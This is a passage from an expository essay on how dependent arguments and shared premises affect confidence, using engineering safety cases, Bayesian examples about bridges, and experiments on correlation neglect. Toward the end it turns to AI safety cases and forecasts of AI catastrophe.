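| 0.05 | 85.5% | 93.2% |
| 0.10 | 81.0% | 89.1% |

(Bloomfield and Littlewood derive their formula for legs whose assumptions cannot both be true. That is impossible here, since each leg's assumptions are 90% likely to be true, but the same figures follow if two sound legs count as one.)

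In the bottom row, where the assumptions always fail together, the second leg adds nothing in the middle column. In the last column it adds eight percentage points, but only by making misleading evidence less likely, which more testing for the first leg could also do.

Confidence is higher if one leg is a test and the other is a proof. A proof leaves no doubt if its specification is correct, so with the same 10% doubt about its assumptions, it gives 90% confidence on its own. Adding the testing leg raises confidence to 98.1% if the two legs' assumptions are independent, but leaves it at 90% if they always fail together.

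Bloomfield and Littlewood think the legs' assumptions are unlikely to be independent. Engineers who discovered that their tests did not represent real operation would have reason to suspect that they had misunderstood the requirements in other ways, including in the specification. It may be possible to design legs whose assumptions fail together even less often than independent ones would, but this would probably require weaker assumptions, which need more evidence to support the same claim.

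### When a second leg lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a Bayesian network for the combination of testing and proof. It has six variables:

- the software's true failure rate
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle, which decides if the software passed each test, is correct
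- the result of the proof, which they call verification
- the test results
- whether the assessor accepts the claim.

The specification is a common cause of the failure rate, the oracle and the verification result, so an error in it can undermine both the testing and verification legs. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that software always passes verification against an incorrect specification and always passes tests judged by an incorrect oracle.

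In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, each leg on its own leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. This apparently strong case for a second leg depends on the strange belief that the oracle is more likely to be correct if the specification is wrong (71%) than if it is right (38%). Littlewood and Wright describe the correlation between a correct specification and a correct oracle as positive, but it is negative in the probabilities they print. Their formula gives a doubt of about 0.07 if the specification's and oracle's correctness are independent, and 0.09 if the correlation is positive and equally strong.

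Another example does have a positive correlation. The specification and the oracle are each correct with probability 0.8, and both are wrong with probability 0.1, rather than the 0.04 that independence would give. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and the two together leave 0.062. Adding verification to existing test results would therefore remove only about a sixth of an engineer's remaining doubt.

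A second argument leg can lower confidence in the conclusion even when it succeeds. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor starts with 80% confidence that the software meets its target. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. If she has the test results and then learns that verification also succeeded, her confidence falls to 96.7%.

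The fall comes from the assessor's beliefs about specifications. She thinks that only about 1% of systems are free of faults and that verification against a correct specification almost never misses a fault. The software therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing if the specification is correct, but is certain to pass if it is wrong. A pass raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost always wrong too, and then the 10,006 clean tests provide no evidence that the software is reliable. She also expects software built to a wrong specification to be very unreliable. The pass is a sign that the procedure went wrong, as it was when the witnesses all picked the same suspect.

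Littlewood and Wright found this example by numerical search, and they acknowledge that some of its probabilities seem unrealistic. They say their results show only what might happen when real experts assess real systems. When each leg supported the claim on its own, they also could not find a case of the reverse, where adding clean tests to successful verification lowered confidence. Even so, the example suggests asking, before adding a leg, whether that leg would be more likely to succeed if the shared assumption were false.

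### The effective number of sources

When sources give numerical estimates, a correlation can summarise how much they overlap. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case has n unbiased, equally precise estimates whose errors are jointly normal, with the same correlation r between every pair. The effective number of sources is then

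n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To see why, suppose each estimate has variance σ². The average of n estimates has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, while the average of m independent ones has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the formula. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, because averaging cancels each source's own errors but not the errors all sources share.

| Correlation | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | Limit |
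|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

If five engineers estimate the load a footbridge can carry and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the council learns less than it would from two independent engineers.

The formula can also work reasonably well for yes-or-no judgements. The jurors who were each right 66% of the time, and whose shared evidence was misleading 10% of the time, had a correlation of 0.064, so any number of them would be worth at most about 16 independent jurors. A majority of 15 independent jurors with the same competence would be right 90.2% of the time, very close to the true limit of 90%.

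But if the shared evidence is misleading only 1% of the time, the correlation falls to 0.0075 and the limit on the effective number rises to about 134. A majority of that many independent jurors would be wrong in about one case in a million, while a majority of the real jurors, however many there are, would still be wrong in one case in 100. A rare shared failure barely affects the correlation, yet it can account for nearly all the remaining risk. The effective number is therefore a poor guide for safety claims, where rare failures are often the main concern.

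Looking at the underlying evidence is better, if possible. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) recommend pooling everyone's evidence and counting the shared part once. Suppose two people with little prior information about an urn each see six white balls and four blue ones drawn from it, and each estimates that 60% of the balls are white. If they watched different draws, the pooled evidence is twelve white and eight blue, and the estimate stays at 60%. But if they saw the same six white balls and different blue ones, the pooled evidence is only six white and eight blue, so their joint estimate should be about 43%, lower than either person's own.

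No correction based only on their two estimates could give this answer. The same can happen with arguments. If two reviewers found their reasons for a conclusion in the same paper but found their objections separately, they should be less confident together than either was alone.

### Varied evidence

The variety-of-evidence thesis in the philosophy of science holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than evidence of one kind. Bovens and Hartmann used their model of unreliable instruments to argue that the thesis has exceptions.

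Suppose a councillor has 10% credence that a bridge is unsafe, and thinks each gauge has a 20% chance of working. A working gauge is always right. A broken one shows "danger" at random 10% of the time. One "danger" reading raises her credence to 28%. A second raises it to 58% if it comes from a different gauge, but to 74% if from the same one.

The same gauge does better because a broken one would show "danger" twice in a row only 1% of the time. The second reading therefore raises her credence that the gauge works from 20% to 71%. In this model, repeating a positive reading on the old gauge beats using a new one whenever

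P(gauge works) / P(gauge is broken) < 1 − 2a

where a is the probability that a broken gauge gives a positive reading.

The philosopher François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources may be systematically biased rather than random. If 10% of broken gauges are stuck at "danger" and the rest at "safe", a second reading from the same gauge adds nothing.

| How gauges fail | Second "danger" from the same gauge | Second "danger" from a new gauge |
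|---|---|---|
| Random readings | 74% | 58% |
| Stuck on one reading | 28% | 58% |

Claveau found that the variety-of-evidence thesis holds if unreliable sources are systematically biased and full independence is compared only with full dependence, but that it has exceptions when sources can be partly independent.

An argument with a false premise is usually like a stuck gauge. If a computer model overstates the wind load on a bridge, every calculation that uses the model will tend to err in the same direction. So the case for variety is stronger for arguments that share a premise than Bovens and Hartmann's example might suggest.

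Scientists have a similar problem when several models give the same result. In robustness analysis, they change a model's simplifying assumptions to see whether the result still holds. For example, an engineer whose model of a bridge assumes steady wind could run it again with gusts. If the bridge still fails, the assumption of steady wind probably wasn't responsible for the result. But if both versions use the same figure for soil strength, the second run doesn't reduce doubt about that figure.

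Lorenzo Casini and Jürgen Landes defend robustness analysis on Bayesian grounds, with a case study from macroeconomics. They argue that a robust result can confirm a hypothesis even when the models are highly simplified, but that in some circumstances robustness analysis weakens confirmation. The amount of confirmation depends on how the models differ, so a hundred models that vary only the wind could provide less than two that also use different soil surveys.

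Separate research groups can share errors too. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a 1986 study by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, which found that physicists had been overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had estimated physical constants, such as the speed of light. They were overconfident even though physicists around the world could repeat one another's measurements.

### Choosing the next argument

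The councillor has read five arguments based on the same computer model. Before reading them, she had a credence of 10% that the bridge is unsafe and 80% that the model is sound. The five arguments raised her credence that the bridge is unsafe to 33%.

| What she learns next | Credence that the bridge is unsafe |
|---|---|
| A sixth argument from the same computer model | 34% |
| Any number of further arguments from it | At most 36% |
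| An argument with a Bayes factor of 3 that does not use it | 60% |
| The computer model is sound | 78% |
| The computer model is unsound | 10% |

The sixth argument has a Bayes factor of 1.67 on its own, but only 1.06 once she has the other five. The independent argument, which could be as simple as an inspector's report of cracks, keeps its full factor of 3 and would support the conclusion more than any number of calculations.

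Checking the computer model is also more useful than another calculation. If the model is sound, all five arguments become stronger, and if it isn't, the councillor avoids spending money on a bridge because of a software error. So she should look for evidence about the shared premise, or for an argument that would still hold if that premise were false.

She can test whether a new argument qualifies by supposing the premise false, as when checking a premise table. An argument that uses a different method may still fail this test. For example, an inspector who looks for cracks only where the computer model predicts them may find some harmless ones and report them as confirmation.

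### Many weak arguments

Some people prefer many weak arguments to one strong one, an approach Jonah Sinick defended in his 2013 essay *Many Weak Arguments vs. One Relatively Strong Argument*. The case for it is that any argument can contain a flaw nobody has noticed, and when there are many, the others can still support the conclusion.

If their flaws are independent, ten weak arguments can support a conclusion much more strongly than one long chain of reasoning. Ten arguments with a Bayes factor of 1.5 each have a joint factor of about 58. A long chain might have a factor of 1,000 if it were sound, but a 10% chance that it contains an error that would lead to the same conclusion whether or not the conclusion is true reduces its factor to about 10.

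The comparison changes if the weak arguments share a premise. If that premise has a probability of 0.8, their joint Bayes factor is 4.9, about half that of the long chain. More generally, in the model of the engineers' reports, arguments that share a premise can outweigh an independent argument with a Bayes factor of K only if the probability that the premise is false is below 1/K. For a Bayes factor of 20, that probability must be below 5%.

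The joint strength of many weak arguments is also sensitive to small errors in judging each one. If the ten arguments really have a factor of 1.2 each rather than 1.5, their joint factor is about 6 instead of 58. Someone who wants the conclusion to be true could easily overrate them all by that much. Her bias is then a common cause of all ten errors, even if the arguments share no premise. Relying on many weak arguments therefore works best when they come from different kinds of evidence and someone with no stake in the conclusion has judged their strength.

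### Confidence in assurance cases

A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system has some important property. Methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance case differ mainly in how they handle dependence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how much the choice of method matters, using three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

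| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal share of the risk | 85% |
| Each is a separate leg, and their doubts overlap completely | 90% |
| Each is a separate leg, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

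The third row uses higher confidences for the second and third claims, 89% and 95%, because it takes the earlier claims as given.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend choosing a calculation that fits the reasoning at each step of the argument. For independent legs, they multiply the doubts about each leg. They warn that this can be badly wrong for weak legs. Two legs with 49% confidence each would give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but anything from 49% to 98% if they are not.

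Multiplying the doubts left by two arguments can overstate confidence even when their evidence is independent. Suppose an engineer was 80% confident before seeing either argument, and each alone would raise this to 90%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives a confidence of 99%. Bayes' rule gives 95.3%, because both 90% figures already include the initial 80%.

Another part of the method can understate what one more argument adds. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%. The engineers are only 90% sure that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent enough, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. But if the only worry is that the two overlap,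 testing would still give 95% confidence when they do. Weighting 99.5% by 0.9 and 95% by 0.1 gives about 99%.

For more complicated dependence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, and they adapt Littlewood and Wright's as an example. With the probabilities they use, a faulty system passes its tests 33% of the time. That falls to 13% when they add a check on whether the specification is clear enough to test against and require a good result before testing begins. They admit that the probabilities are invented, but the example shows how evidence about a shared premise can make an existing leg more useful. They warn that software cannot build such a network from an assurance case, because the case does not record how its claims depend on one another.

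Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Suppose eight observations, all favourable, give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If a second source has eight more favourable observations and is independent of the first, the method adds the two sets together and belief rises to 0.89. If the sources are dependent, it averages them and belief stays at 0.8. To avoid discounting a claim twice for the same doubtful assumption, Herd and colleagues mark each assumption as used after allowing for it. This helps within one line of reasoning, but an assessor still has to notice when two lines of reasoning depend on the same assumption and choose the right way to combine them.

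Many practitioners distrust these numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby report that few participants in surveys and interviews about assurance cases were enthusiastic about quantitative methods. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods and found that all of them could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their own method avoids these problems because engineers must first check the logic of the case and deal with objections. They use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak points, and they suggest trying different assumptions about dependence when nobody knows which is right.

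Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied an argument that an AI system was not capable enough to add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks. The small fragment they examined had seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. They thought this would be very hard, especially for judgements about future events, and that a complete safety case would be harder still.

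They divided another claim, that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week, into three necessary steps. They were 48% confident that monitoring would detect new kinds of attack within a day, 81% that the developer would then update the safety case in time, and 56% that it would then take the system offline. Multiplying these gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that multiplication was correct here, because each estimate assumed that the previous steps had succeeded.

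Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help. Suppose each of the seven components were supported by two arguments, each giving 92% confidence. If the doubts about the two arguments were independent, we could multiply them, giving 99.4% confidence in each component and about 96% overall. But if both arguments for a component depended on a premise with a 2% chance of being false, and would fail if it were false, confidence in that component could not exceed 98%. If each component had a different premise of this kind, and the doubts about these premises were independent, overall confidence could not exceed 87%.

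If all seven components depended on the same premise, the limit would be 98%, because the 2% doubt would apply only once. That premise might be that the developer's tests had revealed everything the AI system could do. A shared premise makes a second leg less useful, but it makes a chain of necessary steps more likely to hold than if each step had its own premise, because the steps tend to succeed together.

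## Obtaining probabilities from people without double-counting

Analysts who apply these formulas to real questions usually have to ask people for the probabilities. The order and wording of the questions matter because someone judging a route may already have allowed for her doubts about the shared premise, in which case applying the formula counts those doubts twice.

### The order of the questions

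The analyst should ask for:

1. The credence in each shared premise. If there are two, ask for the second premise given that the first is true, and again given that it is false.
2. The probability of each route, given that the premises it needs are true.
3. The probability of each route, given that they are false. These answers supply the leak, together with anything that could bring about the conclusion without a listed route.
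4. A direct estimate of the conclusion, before the person sees the total calculated from her other answers.

Suppose the analyst skips the first question and asks the footbridge engineer how likely it is that scouring will destroy the bridge in the next thirty years. She says 0.30, because she gives a serious flood a probability of 0.4 and thinks scouring would destroy the bridge in 75% of such floods. If the analyst mistakes her answer for a probability given a flood and multiplies it by 0.4, he gets 0.12, which counts her doubt about the flood twice. He should have asked her to suppose that a serious flood had come and then say how likely scouring would be to destroy the bridge. If he makes the same mistake for all five routes, the total falls only from 0.40 to 0.33, so the mistake is harder to spot in a long list.

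For arguments that are evidence, the second and third questions change. The analyst asks how likely each argument would be to turn up if the conclusion were true and if it were false, first supposing that the shared premise is true and then that it is false. He should ask about the premise before the person reads the arguments, because the formula needs her earlier credence and she may not be able to reconstruct it afterwards.

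It is best to ask for the direct estimate on a different day, because someone who has just answered the other questions may work out the total in her head instead of making a fresh judgement.

### When the totals disagree

| Mismatch | Possible reason | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| The direct estimate is well above the calculated total | The list lacks a route, the leak is too small, or she answered the route questions without supposing the premise true | How could the conclusion be true if every listed route failed? |
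| The direct estimate is well below the calculated total | Two routes are really one, or the premise changed meaning between questions | What did you picture when you supposed the premise true? |
| The direct estimate is close to the total for independent routes | She counted the premise afresh for each route | If one route failed because the premise was false, how likely are the others? |
| The direct estimate equals the probability of the likeliest route | She may have thought about only that route | If that route were impossible, how likely would the conclusion be? |

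Suppose the engineer gives a flood a probability of 0.4, each of the five flood routes 0.75, and a fire 0.05 if there is no flood. The calculated total is 0.43, but her direct estimate is 0.25. The analyst asks what she pictured and learns that her answers about the routes assumed water over the deck, while her 0.4 covered any flood that closes the riverside road. She gives a flood over the deck a probability of 0.2 and thinks smaller floods are harmless. If the chance of fire is 0.05 whenever there is no flood over the deck, the total becomes 0.24.

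Either the calculated total or the direct estimate could be the more accurate one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people usually give a list of specific causes a higher total probability than they give the event itself. The calculated total may therefore be too high because the list is long, but the direct estimate may also be too low because the person forgot some causes. If the analyst can't find the reason for a gap, she should report both figures rather than average them.

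### Correlation neglect

The direct estimate is a poor check on double-counting if people also double-count when making it. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating dependent sources as if they were independent.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12, then the average of 12 and each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). Participants knew how the computers produced the numbers, so the second group could recover the original four estimates and should have given the same answers as the first. Someone who just averages the second set gets 9.88, because all four numbers include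 the 12.

The true number in that round was 10, so the careless answer happened to be closer. In this experiment, double-counting makes estimates move too far towards whatever the first computer reported, but it does not push them up or down on average.

The main experiment had 94 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, and another 94 took part for triple the stakes. Across both versions, people who saw overlapping numbers gave significantly different answers from those who didn't in nine rounds out of ten. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. Their appendix reports that the median in the main experiment was 0.68 for people who saw the overlapping numbers and 0.05 for the others. With triple the stakes, the median for people who saw the overlapping numbers was almost the same, at 0.65. Most people scored close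 to either 0 or 1, so a typical group contains some who correct for the overlap and some who ignore it.

Follow-up experiments suggest that people mainly have trouble noticing the overlap. The neglect disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. It returned when participants saw four overlapping numbers from the same two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. It fell by about 0.25 on the scale when participants alternated between rounds with and without overlap, which drew their attention to the difference. These results support asking about the shared premise separately, although an unstated premise must be harder to notice than an overlap that the instructions explain.

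In one extension of their study, Enke and Zimmermann had participants read newspaper reports of professional forecasts of economic growth, including a joint forecast by several German institutes and a separate one by an institute that had contributed to it. The participants again seemed to neglect the overlap, but the study did not test the professional forecasters themselves. People with better school grades and reasoning scores neglected the overlap less, so professionals might do better than students. However, trading with feedback in an experimental market did not correct the neglect in participants who showed it.

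### One source repeated four times

Correlation neglect also affects how people read the news. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 adults in three groups of 80. In the first, participants read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both also read one unfavourable article. The third group read one favourable and one unfavourable article.

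People who had read four experts were 15 points more confident than the third group, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve. Those who had read one expert four times were 13 points more confident than the third group. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, and participants generally remembered which experts the articles cited.

It can be reasonable to give the repeated expert some extra weight, since four journalists might have chosen him because he was the best. To reduce this possibility, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax proposal, and the result was similar. In a further experiment, they first asked participants which kind of agreement was more believable. Half chose articles with separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose articles with the same source. Those who had chosen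 separate sources were then 20 points above the baseline after reading separate sources and 14 points above it after reading a single source. Yousif and colleagues treat this as the same illusion because the gap was not statistically significant. But the comparison involved only 79 people, so it can't rule out that participants partly corrected for the repetition.

In the last experiment, about reports of a bear on a school campus, people did discount repetition. When all the reports came from one witness, confidence was 19 points lower than when they came from several, and only 4 points above the baseline. Perhaps people easily see that repeating one person's sighting does not add another, while readers of economic commentary can imagine that each writer has added some judgement.

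In the research behind Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes proposed a related explanation in 2022, that people are often unsure whether supposedly separate sources are independent. Four experts may have used the same data, and then citing all four is not much better than citing one. When the experimenters made it clear that the original sources had used independent data, participants distinguished better between real agreement and repetition. Part of the illusion may therefore come from reasonable doubt about whether the sources are independent, and an analyst can reduce that doubt by telling people where each source's evidence came from.

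Clear information doesn't always help, though. Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, ran three experiments in which people used informants' testimony to judge which of two urns some balls had come from. The informants either relied only on their own observations or also considered what earlier informants had said. Participants changed their beliefs as testimony accumulated, but generally by the same amount whether or not the informants were independent.

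### Shared backgrounds and shared evidence

People do better when the common cause is a shared background. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, ran two experiments with 100 people each. Every participant read one scenario in which three economists were completely certain that the UK stock market would crash within six months, and another in which three biologists were certain that Norway's salmon population would grow. After each scenario, participants learned something about where the experts had studied.

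In the first experiment, participants learned that the experts had all attended the same school, which had either an excellent or a poor reputation. They lowered their belief in the claim, particularly when the reputation was poor. In the second, participants learned whether the experts had attended the same school or different ones, but not how good the schools were. Belief fell only among those told that the experts had attended the same school. For the stock market, this pattern appears only when each group is analysed separately, so the evidence is weaker than for the salmon.

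Participants also revised their opinion of the experts as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. The first economist to forecast a crash lost credibility, because a crash seemed unlikely, and regained it as others agreed with him. But Madsen and colleagues tested only the direction of these changes, so a participant who lowered her belief far too little on learning that the experts shared a school would still have matched the prediction.

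Shared evidence seems to be harder for people to handle than a shared background. *Shared Evidence*, a 2019 paper by Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, reports that lay people did not allow for it when they updated their beliefs, and did not necessarily prefer more varied evidence. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked 480 people to play an insurance investigator looking into a warehouse fire that one expert had already called arson. When choosing whom to consult next, most participants did prefer an expert who had not seen the first report to one who had, but the independent expert's report moved their beliefs no more than the other's. This may be partly due to the design, since everyone read both of these later reports and had to imagine not having seen the one they read first.

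Beliefs about dependence can depend on whether someone likes the conclusion. Young, Madsen and de-Wit (2024), in *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, simulated a listener who hears three sources agree and is unsure how independent they are. The less plausible she finds their claim, the more dependent she concludes they are. This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, but it means two people with opposite views can each decide that the other side's sources are repeating one another. In an experiment with 351 British participants, Young and colleagues also found that people's beliefs can move apart when they hear the same conflicting testimony but have different information about which side's sources are more independent. An analyst should therefore have people draw up a premise table for both sides of a question, since they may look harder for shared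 premises in arguments they reject.

None of these experiments on testimony measured how well professional forecasters allow for dependence.

### When a dependent source is worth more

Pilditch and colleagues point out that a source who knows what another has said can be more informative than an independent one, depending on whether the two agree and whether both have reported. Lay people, they add, fail to appreciate this. Discounting every dependent source would therefore be a mistake.

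Suppose a councillor starts with a 50% credence that a bridge is unsafe, and that two inspectors each reach the right finding on their own 80% of the time. The second inspector reads the first one's report before writing hers. If her finding conflicts with it, she rechecks her work. She then keeps her finding 60% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong, and otherwise adopts the first inspector's verdict.

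| What the councillor hears | Credence if the second inspector is independent | Credence if she has read the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "unsafe" | 94% | 88% |
| The first says "safe", the second says "unsafe" | 50% | 75% |
| Only the second reports, and says "unsafe" | 80% | 86% |

If the second inspector has read the first report, her agreement with it is weaker evidence than an independent inspector's, because she might only be deferring to it. Her disagreement is stronger evidence, because she has contradicted a colleague after checking her own work. Her report is also stronger evidence for a councillor who hasn't seen the first one, since it then reflects some of what the first inspector found. These results depend on her being more likely to keep a right finding than a wrong one. If she kept both equally often, her disagreement would be exactly as strong as an independent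 inspector's.

An analyst who asks several people for probabilities should find out whether they have read one another's estimates and which of them disagreed with what they read.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A person can also go wrong by dividing a claim into steps and multiplying their probabilities. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance of surviving each stage, Trump's chance of winning the nomination was about 2%, but he won. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

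One surprising result does not prove that the 2% estimate was wrong. But a candidate who had survived five stages would probably be stronger than Silver had thought at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%. People who estimate the chance of passing each stage using only what they know now leave out what they would learn from success at the earlier stages.

Suppose a new footbridge requires the council to fund it, the planners to approve the design and a landowner to sell the site. Public support will be strong with probability 0.5. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if support is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. Given the level of support, the steps are independent.

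| Step | Probability on its own | Probability given that the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The council votes for the money | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The planners approve the design | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| The landowner sells the site | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Product | 0.125 | 0.365 |

Only the second product is the probability that all three steps succeed. The council's vote is evidence of public support, which makes the planners' approval more likely, and the vote and approval together make a sale more likely. The questions "Will the landowner sell?" and "Will the landowner sell if the council has voted for the money and the planners have approved?" sound alike, but the answers here are 0.50 and 0.89.

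Yudkowsky's second objection is that people leave out alternative paths. For example, if the landowner refuses, the council might build a few metres upstream. Suppose a plan has six independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8, and when a step fails there is a 50% chance that something else does its job. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 26%, but the plan's chance of success is 53%.

He also thinks people avoid probabilities close to 1. Ten steps that each have a conditional probability of 0.99 will all succeed about 90% of the time. A cautious person who says 0.9 for each step gets 35% for all ten, so adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

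Defenders of splitting can reply that an unsplit estimate has the same faults, but hidden. Someone who immediately gives the new bridge a 12% chance may have thought of three obstacles, put the chance of overcoming each at 50%, and multiplied. If she writes the steps down, a colleague can ask whether the third probability assumes the first two steps succeeded, or whether there is another site. The fallacy is a reason to ask better questions about the steps, but it doesn't support a high estimate made without them.

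A useful test is to split the opposite claim into steps too. Keeping the old bridge also requires several things to go right, such as the bridge surviving floods and the council continuing to pay for repairs. If one person's steps give a 12% probability of building a new bridge and another list gives 20% for not building one, the missing 68% comes from possibilities that neither list covers or from probabilities that are too low.

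Long chains of conditional questions are hard to answer, because by the tenth step the person has to imagine that nine uncertain things have already happened. Conditioning each step on a shared premise can make this easier, because the person only has to imagine one thing at a time. The analyst could ask for the probability of strong public support, then for the probability of each step given strong support and given weak support. The probability of all three steps is then 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 0.365 again.

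### Conditional trees

The analyst also has to decide which premises to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find the events that would most change a forecast. An interviewer starts with a question about the distant future and asks an expert which earlier events would change her mind about it. For each event, she gives its probability and her forecast for the original question if the event happens and if it doesn't. The interviewer can then ask what she would want to know next if the event had happened, which adds another branch to the tree.

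Her answers must satisfy one condition, which is also a check for double-counting:

forecast now = P(event) × forecast if it happens + P(no event) × forecast if it does not

Suppose a forecaster gives a conclusion a probability of 5%. She also says that an event with a 20% chance of happening would raise her forecast to 15%. Her forecast must then fall to 2.5% if the event doesn't happen. If she says it would stay at 5%, her answers conflict.

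A less dramatic event can be more useful to ask about. The event just described would change the forecast by 10 percentage points in the 20% of cases where it happens and by 2.5 points in the others, an average of 4 points. Another event might raise the forecast from 5% to 50% but have a probability of only 1%. Its average effect would be 0.9 points, because it will almost certainly not happen and she would learn very little from its absence.

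In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute applied the method to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome than AI catastrophe. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) produced 75 questions. The institute then used conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters to compare questions from the interviews with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones.

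This is a large difference, but it comes from eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds. They might react differently when the events occur, and the study does not show that the questions make forecasts of extinction more accurate. It suggests that people seldom find the most informative questions without looking for them. Shared premises are good subjects for such questions, since a single answer changes the probability of every route that needs the premise.

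### Averaging totals and averaging inputs

When several people answer the same questions, an analyst who wants one figure can calculate a total from each person's answers and average the totals, or average the answers to each question and calculate a total from the averages. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose two people estimate the probability that a flood will destroy a bridge. Ann thinks the probability of a flood is 0.9 and the probability that a flood would destroy the bridge is also 0.9, so her overall probability is 0.81. Ben answers 0.1 to both questions, so his overall probability is 0.01. The average of their overall probabilities is 0.41. Averaging their answers to each question first gives 0.5 for both, and multiplying those gives 0.25.

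The gap arises because Ann is higher than Ben on both questions. In general, for a total that is the product of two inputs,

average of totals = product of the average inputs + covariance of the inputs

Here the covariance is 0.16. If Ann had said 0.9 and 0.1, and Ben 0.1 and 0.9, the covariance would be −0.16. Each would have a total of 0.09, but averaging the inputs would still give 0.25, nearly three times what either believes. Anyone who wants a single estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers, who gave separate probabilities for his premises, has to make the same choice.

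Averaging totals is usually better when each person has thought about the whole question, because each total combines answers that belong to one view of the world. Averaging inputs makes sense when people know about different parts of the question. If Ann is a hydrologist and Ben a structural engineer, the analyst should probably take the flood probability mainly from her and the bridge's chance of surviving a flood mainly from him.

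The two methods also give different answers after new evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben learn that there will be a flood. An analyst who averaged their inputs would now give the bridge a 50% chance of destruction. An analyst who averaged their totals because he thought Ann and Ben equally likely to be right should now trust Ann more, since she expected the flood and Ben did not. He should give her view nine times the weight of Ben's, which makes the chance of destruction 0.41/0.5, or 82%.

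Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of the product of their odds. For Ann and Ben's original totals this gives about 17%. The choice matters most when someone gives a tiny probability. If Ben's total were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the ordinary average would hardly move from 0.41, but the geometric mean of the odds would give only 2%. An analyst who uses the geometric mean should therefore check that the smallest answers do not come from people who multiplied unconditional probabilities for a long list of steps.

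## How published estimates of AI catastrophe handle dependence

Many published estimates of AI catastrophe are single judgements, such as researchers' answers to a survey question, and don't show how each person allowed for shared premises. Other authors split the question into parts. Some multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe, and others multiply the probabilities that each way of avoiding it will fail. Both methods allow for dependence if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps or failures. Shared premises can still be hard to find, because a premise can influence several steps without being one of them.

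### Carlsmith's six premises

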